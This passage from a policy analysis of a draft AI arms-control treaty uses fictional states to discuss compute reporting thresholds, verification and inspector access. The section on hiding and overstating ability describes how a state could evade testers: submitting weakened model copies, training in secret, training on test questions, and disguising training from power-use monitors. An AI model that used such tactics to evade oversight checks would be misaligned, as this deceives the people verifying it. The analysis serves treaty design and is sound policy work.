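The reviews have to be quick. Adding the Novichoks to the CWC's Schedules took 600 days from the proposal. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls about 19-fold in that time. With two reviews a year, it would fall only about 2.4-fold between reviews. The agency could also adopt the emergency power in the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which a new limit applies at once and lapses after 30 days unless approved.

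Even with prompt reviews, the reporting line cannot work for long. After five years at the same rate, a line that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would have fallen to about 1.3 × 10²⁰, which a single chip could reach in four days. No agency could test everything above that. Scher and colleagues see the same problem in their own caps, even though they assume efficiency improves only threefold a year. It is the main reason they would also restrict research into better algorithms. A drafter who finds that too drastic should give the rule a fixed life. Finke recommends five years for other reasons, and that is about as long as this rule could work.

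### Which state a firm belongs to

Clause 3 depends on the word "responsible", which is hard to define when an AI company operates in several states. Belland's leading developer might rent chips in Avaria, register its headquarters in Corvia and employ most of its researchers in Belland. If the state where training happens were responsible, Avaria would be in Tier 1 because of a model it may not be able to use. If the state where the headquarters is registered were responsible, the company could change a state's tier by registering elsewhere.

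The safest definition would count a model for every state that hosts its training, houses its developer's headquarters or stores a copy of its parameters. This deliberately overcounts, as SALT II did. It would usefully give Avaria a strong reason to find out what its customers are training, but the drawback is that it might also give Avaria a reason to turn foreign customers away.

Belfield describes two ways an agency could check compliance. It could certify that a country's regulations are good enough, as the international aviation body does, or monitor firms and data centres itself, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. The two-step rule needs direct monitoring, because many of the CWC's parties have had gaps in their reporting rules, and an AI developer looking for lenient regulation would soon find a country with similar gaps. Belfield expects states with strict rules to refuse to sell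 chips to such a "compute haven".

A government and its companies may also want different things, and a state may be unable to use a model that a private firm controls, at least until it passes a law or sends in the police. The treaty has to treat private and state-controlled models alike, because outsiders could not tell when a government had taken control of a private one.

### Hiding ability and overstating it

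Belland has a strong incentive to avoid Tier 1, and could try to do so by giving the testers a weakened copy of its model or by training the model in secret.

The reporting line of 10²⁴ FLOP is much lower than outsiders could enforce from a distance. A site with about 320 chips could reach it in 90 days. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000. In 90 days, 10,000 chips could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Enforcing the rule for runs between 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore depend on honest reports, informers or inspectors on the ground. Belland's run used 20,000 chips for 87 days, which is twice the upper figure, but it could have used 10,000 chips for 174 days and been harder to detect.

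The agency would probably not find a secret site by itself. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigations. In Iraq, inspectors had special powers because the country had just lost a war. An AI treaty should explicitly allow the agency to act on such tips, and should let it demand a visit without publicly accusing anyone. The embarrassment of a public accusation has kept CWC members from ever using challenge inspections.

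Technical monitoring could help at sites that inspectors know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the training. The compute rules governments have adopted so far rely on companies' self-reported figures.

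No rule based on domestic compute covers a model that a state downloads, buys or steals from abroad. In this draft, only the purpose clause would cover such a model.

Some states would rather look stronger than they are. Corvia, which used to lead, might do so to reassure investors or frighten a neighbour. It could train a model on the test questions, or submit a foreign model under a new name. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends keeping some test questions private in a domestic scheme that would adjust companies' computing power according to measured ability. Private questions would expose a model trained on the test, and training records should expose a renamed foreign one. Denying Tier 1 states extra votes removes one motive for exaggerating, but a treaty can't remove the prestige of being thought dangerous.

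### Letting testers in

The whole second step depends on access to models that companies and governments regard as secret. If the agency could test only released models, it would measure Belland at 196 instead of 203.

Arms control has some experience of letting inspectors examine a weapon without revealing how it works. Baker cites New START, under which inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through soft covers that hid their design. For AI, Scher and colleagues propose supervised access to code and data on the developer's premises, with a log of everything an inspector opens and a ban on taking storage devices out. This would protect a company's methods fairly well, but it would do less for a military model, because testing the model's capabilities necessarily reveals them to the inspectors.

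Devices that prove what a chip has computed, without revealing the content, would reduce the need for trust, but they are not ready. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are also the least mature. A meter built into the chip would take between 18 months and four years to develop and about four more to spread widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. A five-year agreement would end before the meter was in wide enough use, so the first version would have to rely on in-person inspections.

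Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones, and that the IAEA began with research reactors. An AI agency could likewise begin with released models and gain access to unreleased ones later. In the meantime, the treaty could presume that any state barring testers has an unreleased model seven points better than its best released one, roughly the gap that Anthropic reported for its own models in November 2026. The boundary for such a state would be 193. Belland's released model would put it in Tier 1, and Avaria, at 185, would stay in Tier 2.
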